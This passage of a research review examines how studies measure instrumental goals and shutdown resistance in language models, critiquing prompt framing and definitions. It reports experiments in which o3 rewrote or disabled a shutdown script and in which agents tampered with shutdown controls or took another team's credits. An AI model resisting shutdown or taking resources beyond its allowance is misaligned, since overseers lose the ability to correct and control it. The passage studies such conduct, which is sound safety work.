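The wording of a test can produce the behaviour it is meant to detect. One InstrumentalEval task puts the model in charge of a climate conference that sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks what actions the model would plan, including "steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", and whether it would consider subtle approaches. GPT-4o's instructions define instrumental behaviour as pursuing goals that nobody explicitly requested, but this prompt comes close to requesting such goals. An SFT model that follows instructions poorly could score lower than a DPO model only because it answers the question less fully.

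Alparslan and colleagues checked whether such framing explains their results. They labelled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and found that tone and two other framing features explained only 15% of the variation in scores. This makes it less likely that a few loaded prompts caused the rise and fall, but the analysis doesn't test whether training changed how readily the model goes along with any prompt.

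Broad definitions cause a different problem. Hahm and colleagues define resource acquisition as requesting information or resources. This covers requests for money or computing power, which are what people usually mean by resource-seeking in an AI, but it would also cover a question such as "Which version of the software are you using?" Asking for missing details is often part of a good answer, and raters may well reward it.

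Suppose 2% of a model's answers include requests for money, computing power or access both before and after preference training, while the share that include only requests for details rises from 10% to 30%. Resource-seeking then rises from 12% to 32% under the broad definition, which counts both kinds of request, but stays at 2% under the narrow one. Rates based on the broad definition therefore can't support a claim about power-seeking unless researchers report the two kinds of request separately.

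Forced-choice questions avoid this ambiguity, but language models can favour an option because of its label or position. Davaripour therefore asks each shutdown question with the options in both orders. Davaripour also treats a choice to keep running as a response to the task and not as evidence of a motive.

### From stated goals to actions

Migliarini and colleagues argue that RLHF teaches models to deny any wish to survive, so direct questions would understate the tendency. This is the reverse of the 2022 finding that RLHF made models express the wish more often. Both could be true, since developers now know about these questions and can train on better answers. But the study tested 23 finished assistants and did not compare them with earlier checkpoints. The models' recommendations about upgrades are also only statements, since no system was actually at risk of replacement.

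Chin describes a behavioural test by Palisade Research in which models solved mathematics problems and learned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs when it was. This large drop suggests that o3 often treated the script as an obstacle to finishing the problems. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites a follow-up analysis that attributes much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

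The same paper tested ten models as agents on seven office and computing tasks with clearer rules. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to finish an analysis before its virtual machine was retired, and could tamper with the shutdown controls to gain time. In another, it could cover a shortfall by taking another team's credits. The researchers checked files and system settings to see what the agent had done, so the results did not depend on the agent's own account.

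The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Whether the official procedure worked mattered most. The agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, but in 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the procedure. Telling the agents that the task was critical had no effect.

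Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their label covers shortcuts that may not be instrumental subgoals in the strict sense. It treats taking another team's credits the same as disabling a shutdown control. It also includes shortcuts that the rules allowed, which make up about 18 of the 86 cases, judging by the published differences between conditions. Without the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, there are 68 cases in 1,260 runs, or 5.4%, so those conditions did not inflate the overall rate. However, three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, and the overall rate is a poor measure of how often agents resist shutdown.

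These results are more consistent than the questionnaire results with the explanation that agents are trying to finish the task. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task than if it did. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later review of the records confirmed, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

Palisade suspects that resistance to shutdown comes partly from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which rewards correct results and may encourage a model to work around obstacles. That would make RLVR the likely source, not human feedback. The fall in instrumental statements late in Olmo 3's RLVR doesn't contradict this, because a model can state such goals less often while becoming more persistent as an agent. Neither agent study compared a model before and after any stage of training. A base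 model would struggle to follow the instructions in these tasks, so the SFT checkpoint is the earliest practical starting point for such a comparison.
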